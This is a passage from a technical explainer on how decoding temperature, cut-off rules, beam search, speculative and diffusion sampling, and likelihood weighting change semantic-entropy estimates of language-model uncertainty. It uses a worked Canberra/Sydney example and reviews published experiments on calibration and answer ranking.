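Treat each of the eight strings in the Australian example as if it were one token: "Sydney" at 0.40, six wordings of Canberra at 0.09 each and "Melbourne" at 0.06. With the temperature at 1, the rules give:

| Rule | Strings kept | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | All eight | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Top-p 0.9 | Sydney, six of Canberra | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
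| Min-p 0.2 | Sydney, six of Canberra | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Top-p 0.5 or top-k 3 | Sydney, two of Canberra | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Min-p 0.25 | Sydney | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy decoding | Sydney | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Top-p 0.9 removes only Melbourne, because reaching 0.9 takes "Sydney" and all six Canberra strings, which total 0.94. Both remaining cities become slightly more probable. Top-p 0.5 keeps "Sydney" and two Canberra strings, which total 0.58, and how the software breaks ties determines which two. Each Canberra string is 0.225 times as probable as "Sydney", so min-p removes all six once its fraction exceeds 0.225, and Canberra's probability falls from 0.57 to zero.

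A cut-off compares single strings, so a meaning loses the most probability when the model spreads it over many wordings. If Canberra had one wording with probability 0.54, top-p 0.5 would keep only that string and give Canberra probability 1. If the same 0.54 were split over six wordings, Canberra would get 0.31, and with twenty it would get 0.11, less than Melbourne's 0.12. With twenty wordings, even top-p 0.9 lowers Canberra from 0.54 to 0.50, because it deletes three of Canberra's strings and keeps Melbourne's single string.

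As with token-level temperature, the effect on a real answer depends on where the wordings first differ. If all six Canberra answers begin with the token "Canberra", the first token has three options, with probabilities of 0.54 for Canberra and 0.40 and 0.06 for the other two cities. Top-p 0.5 then gives Canberra probability 1, top-k 3 leaves all three cities at their original values, and greedy decoding answers Canberra rather than Sydney. Removing tokens after the city is chosen only reduces the number of ways to phrase the answer.

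### Cut-offs that move with temperature

The software applies the cut-off after temperature, so changing T can change which tokens survive. At T = 0.5, "Sydney" has 0.75 of the probability, so top-p 0.9 keeps it and only four Canberra strings. It deletes the other two Canberra strings, which leaves Canberra with 0.17. If the software made the cut before applying temperature, it would delete only Melbourne, and Canberra would have 0.23 at T = 0.5.

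Temperature shifts the min-p cutoff further. A token survives min-p with fraction m if (p/p_max)^(1/T) ≥ m, or equivalently p/p_max ≥ m^T, where p is its raw probability and p_max is that of the top token. At m = 0.1, the raw ratio must be at least 0.1 at T = 1, 0.32 at T = 0.5 and 0.01 at T = 2. The ratio for each Canberra string is 0.225, so min-p 0.1 keeps all of them at T = 1 and none at T = 0.5. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature because temperature preserves their order. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes another rule with this property. It uses a sharp drop in the sorted logits, measured relative to the gap between the highest and the lowest, and dividing every logit by T leaves those relative drops unchanged.

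According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, people usually combine a high temperature with a cut-off to avoid sampling from the tail that the temperature has inflated. Top-p can fail to prevent this. In the earlier example, a million off-topic strings made up more than 90% of replies at T = 2. Top-p 0.9, applied after that temperature, has to keep 90% of the inflated distribution. Most of that 90% is off topic, so about 91% of replies would still be off topic. Top-k 50 would keep the eight answers and 42 off-topic strings, which together would make up less than 0.1% of replies. Min-p 0.1 would remove every off-topic string.

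### How deletions compound

A cut-off acts at every token, so the answers it keeps can make up a small part of the raw distribution even when each cut is small. If a rule deletes 5% of the probability at each of twenty steps, the surviving answers had 0.95^20, or 36%, of the raw probability. Such cuts happen even at steps where the model is nearly certain. When the top token has probability 0.95, top-p 0.9 keeps only that token and deletes the other 5%.

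Suppose a twenty-step argument leads to one answer, and at each step the model gives probability 0.95 to the token that continues the argument and 0.05 to a token that leads to a different answer. In the raw distribution, the argument's answer has probability 0.36. Top-p 0.9 raises this to 1 because it removes the alternative token at every step. A temperature of 0.5 raises it only to 0.95, so about one reply in twenty still gives a different answer.

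This difference matters most for a meaning that the model reaches only through an unlikely token. For example, a model answering a question with a false premise might open with "The" 92% of the time and "Actually" 8% of the time, and point out the error only after "Actually". Top-p 0.9 removes "Actually", so the correction's probability falls from 0.08 in the raw distribution to zero. The correction won't appear however many answers someone draws, and reweighting those answers can't recover it. Low temperatures make such a meaning rare, but not impossible. At a whole-answer temperature of 0.1, Melbourne would still have a probability of about six in a billion.

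Deleting unlikely tokens can also improve accuracy. Li and colleagues took the majority answer from several attempts by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With eight attempts, the majority was right 31.6% of the time under plain sampling at T = 1, 38.7% with top-p and top-k together, and 39.0% with min-p. Plain sampling at T = 0.6 did slightly better, at 41.3%. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the differences were about one percentage point. These results fit the earlier argument that sharpening favours the correct answer when wrong answers are scattered, as this model's many mistakes are.

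### Greedy decoding and beam search

Software that accepts a temperature of zero usually switches to greedy decoding, since the formula would divide by zero. Hydari and Iqbal point out that greedy decoding differs from sampling at a temperature near zero when two tokens tie. If "Yes" and "No" both have probability 0.5, sampling at any temperature above zero still gives each of them 0.5, while greedy decoding always picks the same one, typically the one that comes first in the vocabulary.

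Greedy decoding can miss a probable answer that requires choosing a less probable token first. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Tokens* that beam search reduces this risk but doesn't guarantee the most probable answer. In the Australian example, suppose again that all six Canberra answers begin with "Canberra". Greedy decoding takes that token and returns a correct string with probability 0.09. Beam search with a width of 2 keeps "Canberra" at 0.54 and "Sydney" at 0.40 after the first step. At the next step, "Canberra" splits into six strings of 0.09 each, while "Sydney" stays at 0.40. The search returns "Sydney", which is more probable than any single Canberra string but wrong.

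Beam search can also supply a set of answers for measuring uncertainty. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, observe that 30 to 50% of random draws repeat an earlier draw when answers are short. They instead use the M distinct answers from a beam search and weight each by its probability divided by the set's total probability. This amounts to a top-k cut on complete answers. In the Australian example, a beam width of 3 gives Canberra 0.18/0.58, or 0.31 again.

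A beam-search estimate has no random error, but it can be biased. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that it has a lower expected squared error than counting M random draws whenever the M answers found by beam search hold more than 1 − 1/(2√M) of the total probability. For ten answers that is 84%, and 22.7% of 2,000 TriviaQA questions met the condition with the base version of Gemma 3 4B. The estimate can still be more accurate when this condition fails. In the Australian example, three beams hold only 58% of the probability, short of the required 71%. Their estimate for Canberra is 0.31, which is 0.23 too low, but the typical error from counting three random draws is larger, at 0.29. More draws would reduce that error, while repeating the beam search would give 0.31 every time.

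### Speculative sampling and chain-of-thought decoding

Speculative sampling speeds up text generation, and in its exact form it should change no probabilities. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the large target model checks them all at once. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the token's probability under the target model and q is its probability under the draft model. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that are more probable under the target model than under the draft model, in proportion to the difference.

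Suppose the target model gives Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne probabilities of 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06, and the draft model gives them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The software accepts every Canberra proposal, two thirds of the Sydney proposals and six tenths of the Melbourne ones, which yields 0.30, 0.40 and 0.06. It rejects the remaining 0.24. Only Canberra is more probable under the target model than under the draft model, so the software replaces every rejected proposal with Canberra. This raises Canberra to 0.54 and reproduces the target distribution exactly.

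*Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, 2025) compared the spread of meanings under ordinary and speculative sampling. The target model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the draft model had one billion parameters. Each method generated ten summaries for each of 500 news articles at T = 0.4, and an entailment classifier grouped them by meaning. Average semantic entropy was 1.01 for ordinary sampling and 1.10 for speculative sampling, and the average number of clusters was 4.04 and 4.51. The gap in semantic entropy is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent, so it is weak evidence of any change in meaning. Predictive entropy, which Foodeei computed from the probabilities of the generated sequences, fell from 0.386 to 0.307, a gap of about six standard errors, which is too large to be due to chance.

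However, the two set-ups differed in more than speculation. Ordinary sampling also used top-p 0.9, a length penalty and a penalty on repeated three-token sequences, none of which Foodeei lists for speculative sampling. The paper's acceptance rule also differs from the exact one. It accepts a token while p/q exceeds min(1, p/q), with no random element. Taken literally, this accepts only tokens that the target model gives a higher probability than the draft model does, so Canberra would have probability 1 in the example above. The wording may be a slip, and the code may be right. Foodeei also reports better summaries from speculative sampling, which an exact version could not produce on average, so the gaps don't contradict the theory and probably reflect the other settings or the implementation.

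Chain-of-thought decoding changes the distribution by design. It takes the most probable first tokens, ten in Foodeei's experiments, and continues the answer from each one. On 500 questions about Wikipedia passages, average semantic entropy rose from 0.41 to 1.53, and the number of clusters rose from 1.86 to 5.07. Semantic entropy rose from 1.01 to 1.63 on the news summaries and from 0.55 to 0.71 on 164 programming problems.

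Much of this increase comes from the method itself, which gives each first token one answer, however improbable that token is. If the eight strings of the Australian example began with eight different tokens, counting one answer for each would give Canberra 0.75, Sydney 0.125 and Melbourne 0.125, the same probabilities as an extremely high temperature would. Foodeei's version also pruned branches partly by how similar they were in meaning, which can reduce the number of answers that repeat a meaning.

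With chain-of-thought decoding, exact matches on the passage questions fell from 27.6% to 24.3%, but the share of programming problems solved within two attempts rose from 34.3% to 51.0%. Indentation mistakes fell from 165 to 6, which accounted for more than half of the reduction in code errors. The baseline's repetition penalty may have caused many of its indentation mistakes, since code repeats the same spacing from line to line.

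### A second temperature in diffusion language models

All the methods so far generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a row of blanks, predicts a distribution for every blank, fills in some of them and predicts the rest again. It therefore needs rules for which position to fill next and which token to put there. A common choice is to fill the position where the model is most confident.

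In *A Tale of Two Temperatures*, Olausson, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) replace this fixed choice with a random one, picking a position with probability proportional to c^(1/T_pos), where c is the model's confidence at that position and T_pos is the position temperature. A T_pos near zero gives the usual order, and a very high T_pos makes the order completely random. The token temperature still controls which token goes into the chosen position.

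The order in which a model fills in blanks can by itself change a cluster probability. Suppose an answer has two blanks, one for the city and one for a wording that differs in each of the eight strings, and the token temperature is 0.5. Canberra gets 0.64 if the city is filled in first and 0.23 if the wording is, as in the earlier cases of token-level branching. If confidence is the highest probability at a position, which is 0.54 for the city and 0.40 for the wording, the usual rule always starts with the city. At T_pos = 1 the software starts with the city only 57% of the time, and Canberra falls to 0.47, behind Sydney at 0.52. Semantic entropy rises from 0.69 to 0.75 at the same token temperature.

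At token temperature 1, the order would make no difference in this example if the model's predictions for the two positions agreed. Olausson and colleagues argue that in real models they often don't. Some positions, they say, are forks, where the choice of token largely decides the meaning, and the model is overconfident about other positions that depend on the fork. Filling in those positions first leaves little uncertainty about the token at the fork. For a simplified model, they prove that a large enough rise in position temperature increases the average entropy at the fork, and that semantic entropy also rises if that increase is large enough. They also show that, under a further condition on the logits, changing the token temperature never moves the fork earlier in the order.

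The experiments kept the token temperature at 0.8. On the programming problems, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B-Instruct solved 41.8% with one attempt when it filled the most confident position first, and 70.7% with at least one of 64 attempts. When it chose positions at random with a position temperature (T_pos) of 1, it solved 25.9% with one attempt and 76.2% with at least one of 64, so single answers were worse but the set was more varied. A faster variant of the method also spread its final answers more widely on mathematics problems, and with many attempts a majority vote then did worse than with left-to-right generation. For a diffusion model, the probability of a meaning therefore depends on the order in which the blanks are filled, even at temperature 1 with no cut-off.

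## How the estimate depends on counting, weighting and sample size

Once the answers are sorted by meaning, published methods estimate the probability of each meaning by counting answers or by weighting each answer by its likelihood. The two methods estimate different quantities, and the difference has the same form as a change of temperature.

### Adding up likelihoods sharpens the answer

If we draw N answers from a sampler that gives each answer s the probability q(s), the expected number in meaning cluster k is N times the cluster's total probability under q. The fraction of drawn answers in the cluster therefore estimates the cluster's probability under that sampler.

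The alternative adds up the answers' probabilities. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, write the version that Farquhar and colleagues used as

$$\hat p(k)=\frac{\sum_{s\in k}p(s\mid x)}{\sum_{s}p(s\mid x)}$$

where both sums run over the sampled answers. A probable answer now counts twice over, because the sampler draws it often and each draw carries a large weight. Each draw adds p(s) with probability q(s), so the expected numerator after N draws is

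$$N\sum_{s\in k}q(s)\,p(s)\;=\;N\sum_{s\in k}p(s)^2\quad\text{when } q=p$$

Weighting each answer drawn at temperature 1 by its probability has the same effect as squaring the probabilities of complete answers and rescaling, which is whole-answer temperature 0.5. With many draws, the estimate for the Australian example therefore approaches the values calculated earlier for that temperature, 0.23, 0.75 and 0.02, instead of the true 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06. More generally, drawing answers at whole-answer exponent α and weighting them by p to the power β gives the result for exponent α + β. Sampling at whole-answer temperature 0.5 (exponent 2) and then adding raw likelihoods gives the result for exponent 3, where Canberra has probability 0.06.

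Raw likelihoods cause a second problem when the answers are sentences. If one sampled sentence has probability 10⁻⁴ and the other nine have 10⁻⁶ each, the first gets 92% of the weight, so the estimate mostly reflects the meaning of that one sentence.

### Length normalisation is a smaller exponent

Many analysts avoid this by normalising for length. Lamb and colleagues weight each answer by p^(1/L), where L is its number of tokens, and describe this as common practice because raw likelihoods shrink exponentially with length. The weight is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Substituting it into the expected sum gives

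$$\sum_{s\in k}p(s)\,p(s)^{1/L}=\sum_{s\in k}p(s)^{1+1/L}$$

If every answer in the Australian example has five tokens, the exponent is 1.2, which is equivalent to a temperature of about 0.83. The sums are then 0.334 for Canberra, 0.333 for Sydney and 0.034 for Melbourne, which rescale to 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05. Canberra and Sydney swap ranks at this temperature, so an analyst who sampled at temperature 1 would report a tie.

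The exponent depends on the length of each answer, and is 1.5 for two tokens and 1.05 for twenty. When answers differ in length, the weighting therefore does not correspond to any single temperature. If the Canberra answers were sentences of twenty tokens and the other two were two tokens long, the estimate for Canberra would rise to 0.64, because a long answer's average token probability is high even when its total probability is low. A model would look more reliable than it is if its correct answers were long and its wrong answers short, and less reliable if the reverse were true.

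Lamb and colleagues also note that summing may favour larger clusters, and one of the seven measures they compare divides each sum by the number of answers in the cluster. With five-token answers and many draws, this would give Melbourne an estimate of 0.28, because the division removes the effect of cluster size, which is most of the evidence for a cluster's probability.

### Removing duplicates

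The formula does not specify whether an answer drawn four times enters the sum four times or once. If it enters once, and the sample is large enough to contain every string, the raw likelihoods add up to exactly the cluster probability, whatever the sampling temperature. Removing duplicates distorts estimates based on counts, because every string then has equal weight, as it would at a very high temperature. The table gives the Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne estimates after many draws at temperature 1, with five-token answers.

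| Weight on each answer | Duplicates kept | Exponent | Duplicates removed | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (counting) | 0.54, 0.40, 0.06 | 1 | 0.75, 0.125, 0.125 | 0 |
| p | 0.23, 0.75, 0.02 | 2 | 0.54, 0.40, 0.06 | 1 |
| p^(1/5) | 0.48, 0.48, 0.05 | 1.2 | 0.73, 0.16, 0.11 | 0.2 |

Only two of the six combinations recover the raw probabilities, and the second of them needs a sample that has seen everything. In n draws at temperature 1, a string turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so the expected sum over distinct answers is

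$$\sum_{s\in k}p(s)\,\big[1-(1-p(s))^n\big]$$

These sums are in the proportions 0.44, 0.53 and 0.04 for ten draws, and 0.54, 0.40 and 0.06 for fifty. When each string is so improbable that none repeats, the bracket is close to n·p(s), so the sum is again proportional to the sum of squares. Removing duplicates therefore helps with short answers but has almost no effect on full sentences.

*Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* (Park and Cho, 2025) describes the summed likelihoods in Kuhn and colleagues' original presentation as a biased estimator and uses counts for ordinary draws. McCabe and colleagues, however, found little practical difference when they compared the two estimates for five models and four question sets, with ten answers per question at temperature 1. The average total variation distance, which is the largest difference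 between the two estimates for any group of meanings, ranged from 0.001 to 0.053. In the Australian example, the distance would be 0.35 with raw likelihoods.

The researchers did not report whether they normalised for length, but normalisation would explain most of the agreement. They asked for brief full sentences, and at twenty tokens the exponent of 1.05 would change the Australian estimates by only about 0.02. When all ten answers to a question agree, any weighting gives their shared meaning a probability of 1, which also pulls the average down. The result is reassuring for sentence-length answers, but it doesn't cover one-word answers or raw likelihoods.

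### Reweighting draws from another temperature

An analyst who has drawn answers at the wrong temperature can correct for it. Importance weighting gives each draw the weight w = p(s)/q(s), its raw probability divided by its probability under the sampler. The expected weight that falls in cluster k is then

$$N\sum_{s\in k}q(s)\,\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}=N\sum_{s\in k}p(s)$$

which is N times the raw cluster probability. Dividing by the total weight makes the estimates sum to 1.

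At a whole-answer temperature of 0.5, each Canberra wording has probability 0.038, Sydney 0.754 and Melbourne 0.017, so the weights are 2.36, 0.53 and 3.54. A hundred draws give about 23 Canberra answers, 75 Sydney answers and 2 Melbourne answers, and their weighted totals are about 54, 40 and 6. With token-level temperature the method is the same, but q(s) is the product of the tempered and rescaled token probabilities. The software has to record both this product and the product of the original token probabilities for every answer.

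Weighting makes the estimate noisier. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of unweighted draws that would give the same precision. In the Australian example, it is about 59% of N at T = 0.5 and about 87% at T = 2. The loss is smaller at T = 2 because the distribution is flatter, so the rare answers that get large weights at T = 0.5 turn up more often.

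The loss multiplies with each choice in the answer. Suppose an answer involves twenty independent choices, each between tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1. If N answers are drawn at T = 0.9 and reweighted to T = 1, their effective sample size is about 90% of N. At T = 0.7 it is 19%, and at T = 0.5 it is one twenty-thousandth. Reweighting can therefore correct for a small change in temperature with little loss, but it is impractical for long, uncertain answers drawn at T = 0.5. The effective size computed from a sample can be greatly overstated, because the weights look even when the rare answers with huge weights never turn up.

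Cut-offs break the method in a different way, because a deleted answer has q(s) = 0 and is never drawn, so reweighting cannot restore it. When top-p 0.9 removes Melbourne from the eight strings, every surviving string has the same ratio p/q, 0.94, and reweighting leaves Canberra at 0.57 and Sydney at 0.43. The plain average of the weights still estimates how much raw probability the surviving answers hold. An average of 0.94 means that the cut-off deleted 0.06, so Canberra's raw probability is between 0.57 × 0.94 = 0.54 and 0.60, depending on what the deleted answers meant. If the average is 0.36, as in the earlier example of twenty small deletions, the bounds are 0.64 apart, which is too wide to be of much use.

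### Steering towards new meanings

Importance weights also allow an analyst to sample from a deliberately distorted distribution. Ordinary sampling wastes many draws on repeats of the same meaning. Park and Cho therefore generate answers one after another and penalise each candidate token by how closely it would make the unfinished answer resemble an earlier one:

$$\log q(s_i\mid s_{<i})=\log p(s_i\mid s_{<i})-\lambda\max_{s'}E(s_{\le i},s')+\text{const}$$

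Here s′ runs over the earlier answers, and E, between 0 and 1, is the probability of entailment averaged over the two directions. An entailment classifier that Park and Cho retrained slightly to accept unfinished text estimates these probabilities. The strength λ rises as the new answer becomes more similar to an old one. The penalty divides a token's weight by at most e^λ, so the weight never reaches zero and, unlike with a cut-off, every meaning remains possible.

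Uncorrected counts from this sampler would badly misrepresent the model. Park and Cho asked Llama 3 8B Instruct for one way to measure the Hubble constant, the expansion rate of the universe. Eight ordinary answers covered two methods. Eight steered answers added a third, based on the cosmic microwave background, but Park and Cho classed four of the eight as nonsensical. Counting each steered answer equally would give nonsense half the probability. The weights p/q reduce that share because the model itself rarely writes such answers.

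In experiments with 16 answers per question, the effective sample size stayed above 40% of the total, equivalent to about six ordinary draws. In all fifteen pairings of model and question set, semantic entropy from the steered and reweighted answers separated right from wrong answers better than entropy from ordinary draws. The gain in AUROC ranged from 0.01, which is within the noise, to 0.16, for example with OPT-6.7B on TriviaQA, where AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.82.

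These scores don't show that the weights recovered the right probabilities. Park and Cho applied the same estimation procedure to every sampling method, so draws at T = 1 and T = 2 were both meant to estimate the entropy at T = 1 and should have scored alike apart from sampling error. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 0.70 with draws at T = 1 and 0.55 with draws at T = 2. On other tests T = 2 did better, so estimates from sixteen weighted answers are evidently very noisy.

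Park and Cho also try to reduce the noise with a control variate, a correction that subtracts a related quantity whose true average is known. In their printed formula, that quantity is the answers' log-probabilities minus their own weighted average. The weighted sum of these differences is always zero, so the printed correction changes nothing, though the code may differ.

### How much ten draws can show

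Even unweighted counts at temperature 1 are imprecise. The standard error of a probability P estimated from n draws is the square root of P(1 − P)/n, which is 0.16 for P = 0.54 and ten draws. Reducing the whole-answer temperature from 1 to 0.9 lowers Canberra's probability from 0.54 to 0.50. Detecting that shift on this one question, at two standard errors, would take about 1,600 draws at each temperature. With ten draws at each temperature, even the fall to 0.23 at T = 0.5 is about one and a half standard errors.

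Averaging over a thousand questions shrinks the random error about thirtyfold, so experiments can detect temperature effects that are too small to detect on any one question. Averaging does not remove bias, and the estimated probability of the largest cluster, a common measure of confidence, is biased upwards. Suppose a model is evenly split between two meanings. In ten draws one of them will usually lead by chance, and the larger share averages 0.62. With fifty draws it averages 0.56. The same model at the same temperature will therefore appear more overconfident in a study with ten answers per question than in one with fifty.

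Estimates of semantic entropy have the opposite bias and tend to be too low, because small samples often miss rare meanings. In the Australian example, ten draws miss Melbourne 54% of the time, and the entropy estimated from ten draws averages 0.76, while the true value is 0.87. That gap is larger than the effect of raising the temperature from T = 1 to T = 2, which lowered the entropy to 0.83.

The bias is larger still on open-ended tasks. Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, had the language model GPT-4o write programs for 175 competition problems at temperature 1 and grouped the programs by how they behaved on test inputs. Average semantic entropy was 1.22 with 5 programs per problem and 2.23 with 30, and it grew much more slowly after that. An entropy estimated from n programs cannot exceed log n, which is 1.61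 for five programs in natural logarithms, so a small sample limits the estimate to a low value when nearly every program behaves differently. Dai and colleagues chose 30 programs as a compromise between precision and cost.

### Estimating the meanings nobody saw

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited catch, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their methods. The Good–Turing estimate uses the singletons, the meanings that appeared exactly once. If f₁ of the n answers are singletons, the unseen meanings together have an estimated probability of f₁/n. With k meanings observed, the estimated total number of meanings is

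$$\hat S=\frac{k\,n}{n-f_1}$$

If there are three meanings and ten draws give five answers for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne, Melbourne is the only singleton (a meaning drawn once), and the estimate is 3/0.9 ≈ 3.3 meanings. If the draws instead give six for Canberra and four for Sydney, there are no singletons, and the estimate is two, which misses Melbourne. Dividing k, the number of meanings observed, by the coverage treats the meanings as equally probable. They usually aren't, and the estimate then tends to be too low.

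The Chao–Shen estimator uses the same coverage to correct the entropy. It scales down each observed share to make room for unseen meanings, then divides each meaning's term by the chance that it would appear in n draws. For the sample of five, four and one, it raises the entropy from 0.94 to 1.09, further from the true 0.87, because a Melbourne answer appeared by chance. For the sample of six and four, it raises the entropy only from 0.67 to 0.68. Such corrections reduce the bias on average but are unreliable for a single question.

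McCabe and colleagues combine the Good–Turing estimate with a count based on the entailment probabilities between pairs of answers. The combined estimate also works when every answer is a singleton, a case in which Good–Turing would divide by zero. With ten draws, their corrected entropy had the smallest mean squared error in all twenty pairings of model and question set. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 1.68 to 0.80. Their benchmark for the true entropy was the likelihood-weighted estimate from 100 draws at temperature 1, which is itself biased downward and may include a sharpening exponent. The comparison therefore shows that the correction brings the ten-draw estimate closer to the 100-draw estimate, but not that the corrected estimate is accurate.

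They also found that the estimated number of meanings flagged wrong answers about as well as the best of the eleven methods they tested, and better than semantic entropy. The estimate is hard to interpret, though. At any temperature above zero and with no cut-off, a model gives some probability to practically every string, so the full number of meanings is enormous and does not depend on temperature. The estimators instead measure the number of meanings common enough to be detectable from a small sample, which changes with both the temperature and the number of draws.

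## What experiments find when the temperature is fixed, varied or fitted

Researchers who measure semantic entropy have not agreed on a temperature. In 2023 Kuhn and colleagues sampled at 0.5. In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier paper, sampled at 1.0 with top-p and top-k cut-offs. Others have since fitted the temperature to data, combined answers sampled at several temperatures, or reworded the question instead of changing the temperature. The models in all these experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and the open ones have at most 70 billion parameters. Even Lamb and colleagues, who published in May 2026, tested models from 2024. The numbers may therefore not hold for the systems people use in 2026.

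### Why a middle temperature ranked best

Kuhn and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.5 because it balanced varied answers against accurate ones and gave semantic entropy its highest AUROC on TriviaQA. In their tests on OPT, a family of base models, 0.5 was also best for a rival measure, length-normalised entropy over strings. They noted that Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had computed their entropy baseline at 1.0, and that using 1.0 would have made the rival measure look much weaker.

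The best temperature for ranking also depends on how many answers are sampled. As an invented example, suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, each with two possible one-token answers. At T = 1 the model favours one answer by 81 to 1 on easy questions and by 4 to 1 on hard ones. The favoured answer is right 90% of the time on easy questions and two thirds of the time on hard ones. The next table shows how well the entropy of ten sampled answers predicts whether the favoured answer is right, how the model's probability for that answer compares with its accuracy, and how often a single sampled answer is right.

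| Temperature | AUROC from ten draws | Average confidence minus accuracy | Accuracy of one sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | +0.19 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.65 | +0.11 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.61 |

With unlimited draws, the AUROC would be 0.67 at every temperature, because temperature never changes which questions the model is surer about. With ten draws at T = 0.5, all ten answers agree on nearly every easy question but also on 55% of the hard ones, so these questions all have an entropy of zero and can't be ranked against each other. At T = 4, the answers vary so much, even on easy questions, that chance makes the ranking less reliable. A temperature that ranks questions well therefore makes the differences between them visible in a small sample, but this doesn't show that its probabilities are accurate.

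Only T = 2 makes the probabilities match how often the answers are right here. It turns the odds of 81 to 1 and 4 to 1 into 9 to 1 and 2 to 1, the rates at which the favoured answers are right. A single sampled answer is most accurate at the lowest temperature, and greedy decoding would reach an accuracy of 0.78. Low temperatures don't always choose better answers, though, as in the Australian example, where greedy decoding can return "Sydney". So in this simple model, the best temperature for ranking lies between 1 and 2, the best for calibration is 2 and the best for answering is close to 0.

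Kuhn and colleagues reported only the ranking. They argued that measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between a confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), would need the total probability of every possible wording of the right answer, which nobody can compute for free text. Later researchers estimated that probability from samples, with the errors described earlier, so they could also check calibration.

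### One fitted temperature for each model and question set

Lamb and colleagues tested three post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Ministral 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. They used TriviaQA, Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google) and SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage that contains the answer. After four or ten worked examples, the model gave ten answers to each question, and an entailment classifier grouped them. The researchers ran the procedure four times and compared T = 1, T = 0.5 and a fitted temperature.

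Lamb and colleagues fitted a single temperature to the tokens of reference answers, without using clusters. Starting from 1.0, they adjusted it over two passes through about 60,000 questions to reduce a loss. One loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gives the reference tokens high probability. The other, called selective smoothing, uses the negative log-likelihood only where the model's top token is correct. Elsewhere, it is low when the distribution over the whole vocabulary is flat, which pushes the temperature up. The researchers tried several versions of the losses, kept the one whose cluster probabilities had the lowest Brier score on 2,000 further questions, and tested it on another 2,000.

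They repeated this choice for each of their seven ways of scoring a cluster. Three of these appeared earlier: the share of answers, the sum of length-normalised likelihoods and their mean. The "Bayesian" measure multiplies a cluster's share of answers by the likelihoods of all the answers in it. Two variants add an adjustable exponent, either to the whole product or, in the "Gibbs" measure, to the likelihoods alone. Each further answer multiplies in another likelihood below 1, so repetition can lower a meaning's score. If ten draws in the Australian example give five answers for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne, and every answer has five tokens, the Bayesian measure gives Canberra 0.15, Sydney 0.65 and Melbourne 0.19, so Melbourne scores higher than Canberra despite having fewer answers.

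The remaining measure multiplies the summed likelihoods by e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the likelihood shares inside the cluster. For a cluster of a given size, H is largest when the likelihoods are equal, so the formula penalises those clusters most. Lamb and colleagues intend the opposite, a penalty on clusters whose answers have different likelihoods. With equal likelihoods, e^(−H) is one over the number of answers, so the measure equals the mean likelihood.

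The simplest measure, the share of answers, gave these AUROC values for Qwen when its entropy predicted whether an answer from the largest cluster was right:

| Question set | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Fitted | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.766 | 0.834 | 0.853 | 1.80 |
| Natural Questions | 0.693 | 0.749 | 0.769 | 2.41 |
| SQuAD | 0.569 | 0.666 | 0.780 | 1.75 |

The standard errors are below 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the gaps between columns. To measure calibration, Lamb and colleagues sorted the questions by the share of the largest cluster, divided them into groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. An error of 0.08 means that confidence is off by eight percentage points on average. The same counting measure gave:

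| Model | Question set | Fitted temperature | Error at T = 1 | Error at T = 0.5 | Error when fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Llama | Natural Questions | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
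| Qwen | SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Ministral | TriviaQA | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| Ministral | Natural Questions | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Ministral | SQuAD | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

Across all models, question sets and measures, the fitted temperatures range from 1.00 to 2.41. In this table, every model's fitted temperature was highest on Natural Questions, where the models were least accurate, and Qwen's was higher than the other two models' on every set. Accuracy alone doesn't determine the fitted temperature, since Qwen's was higher than Ministral's on Natural Questions even though both answered 33.2% of the questions correctly with beam search. The fitted temperature also depends on how clusters are scored. For Qwen on TriviaQA, it ranges from 1.32 to 2.07 depending on the measure.

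### Two rows that may have changed places

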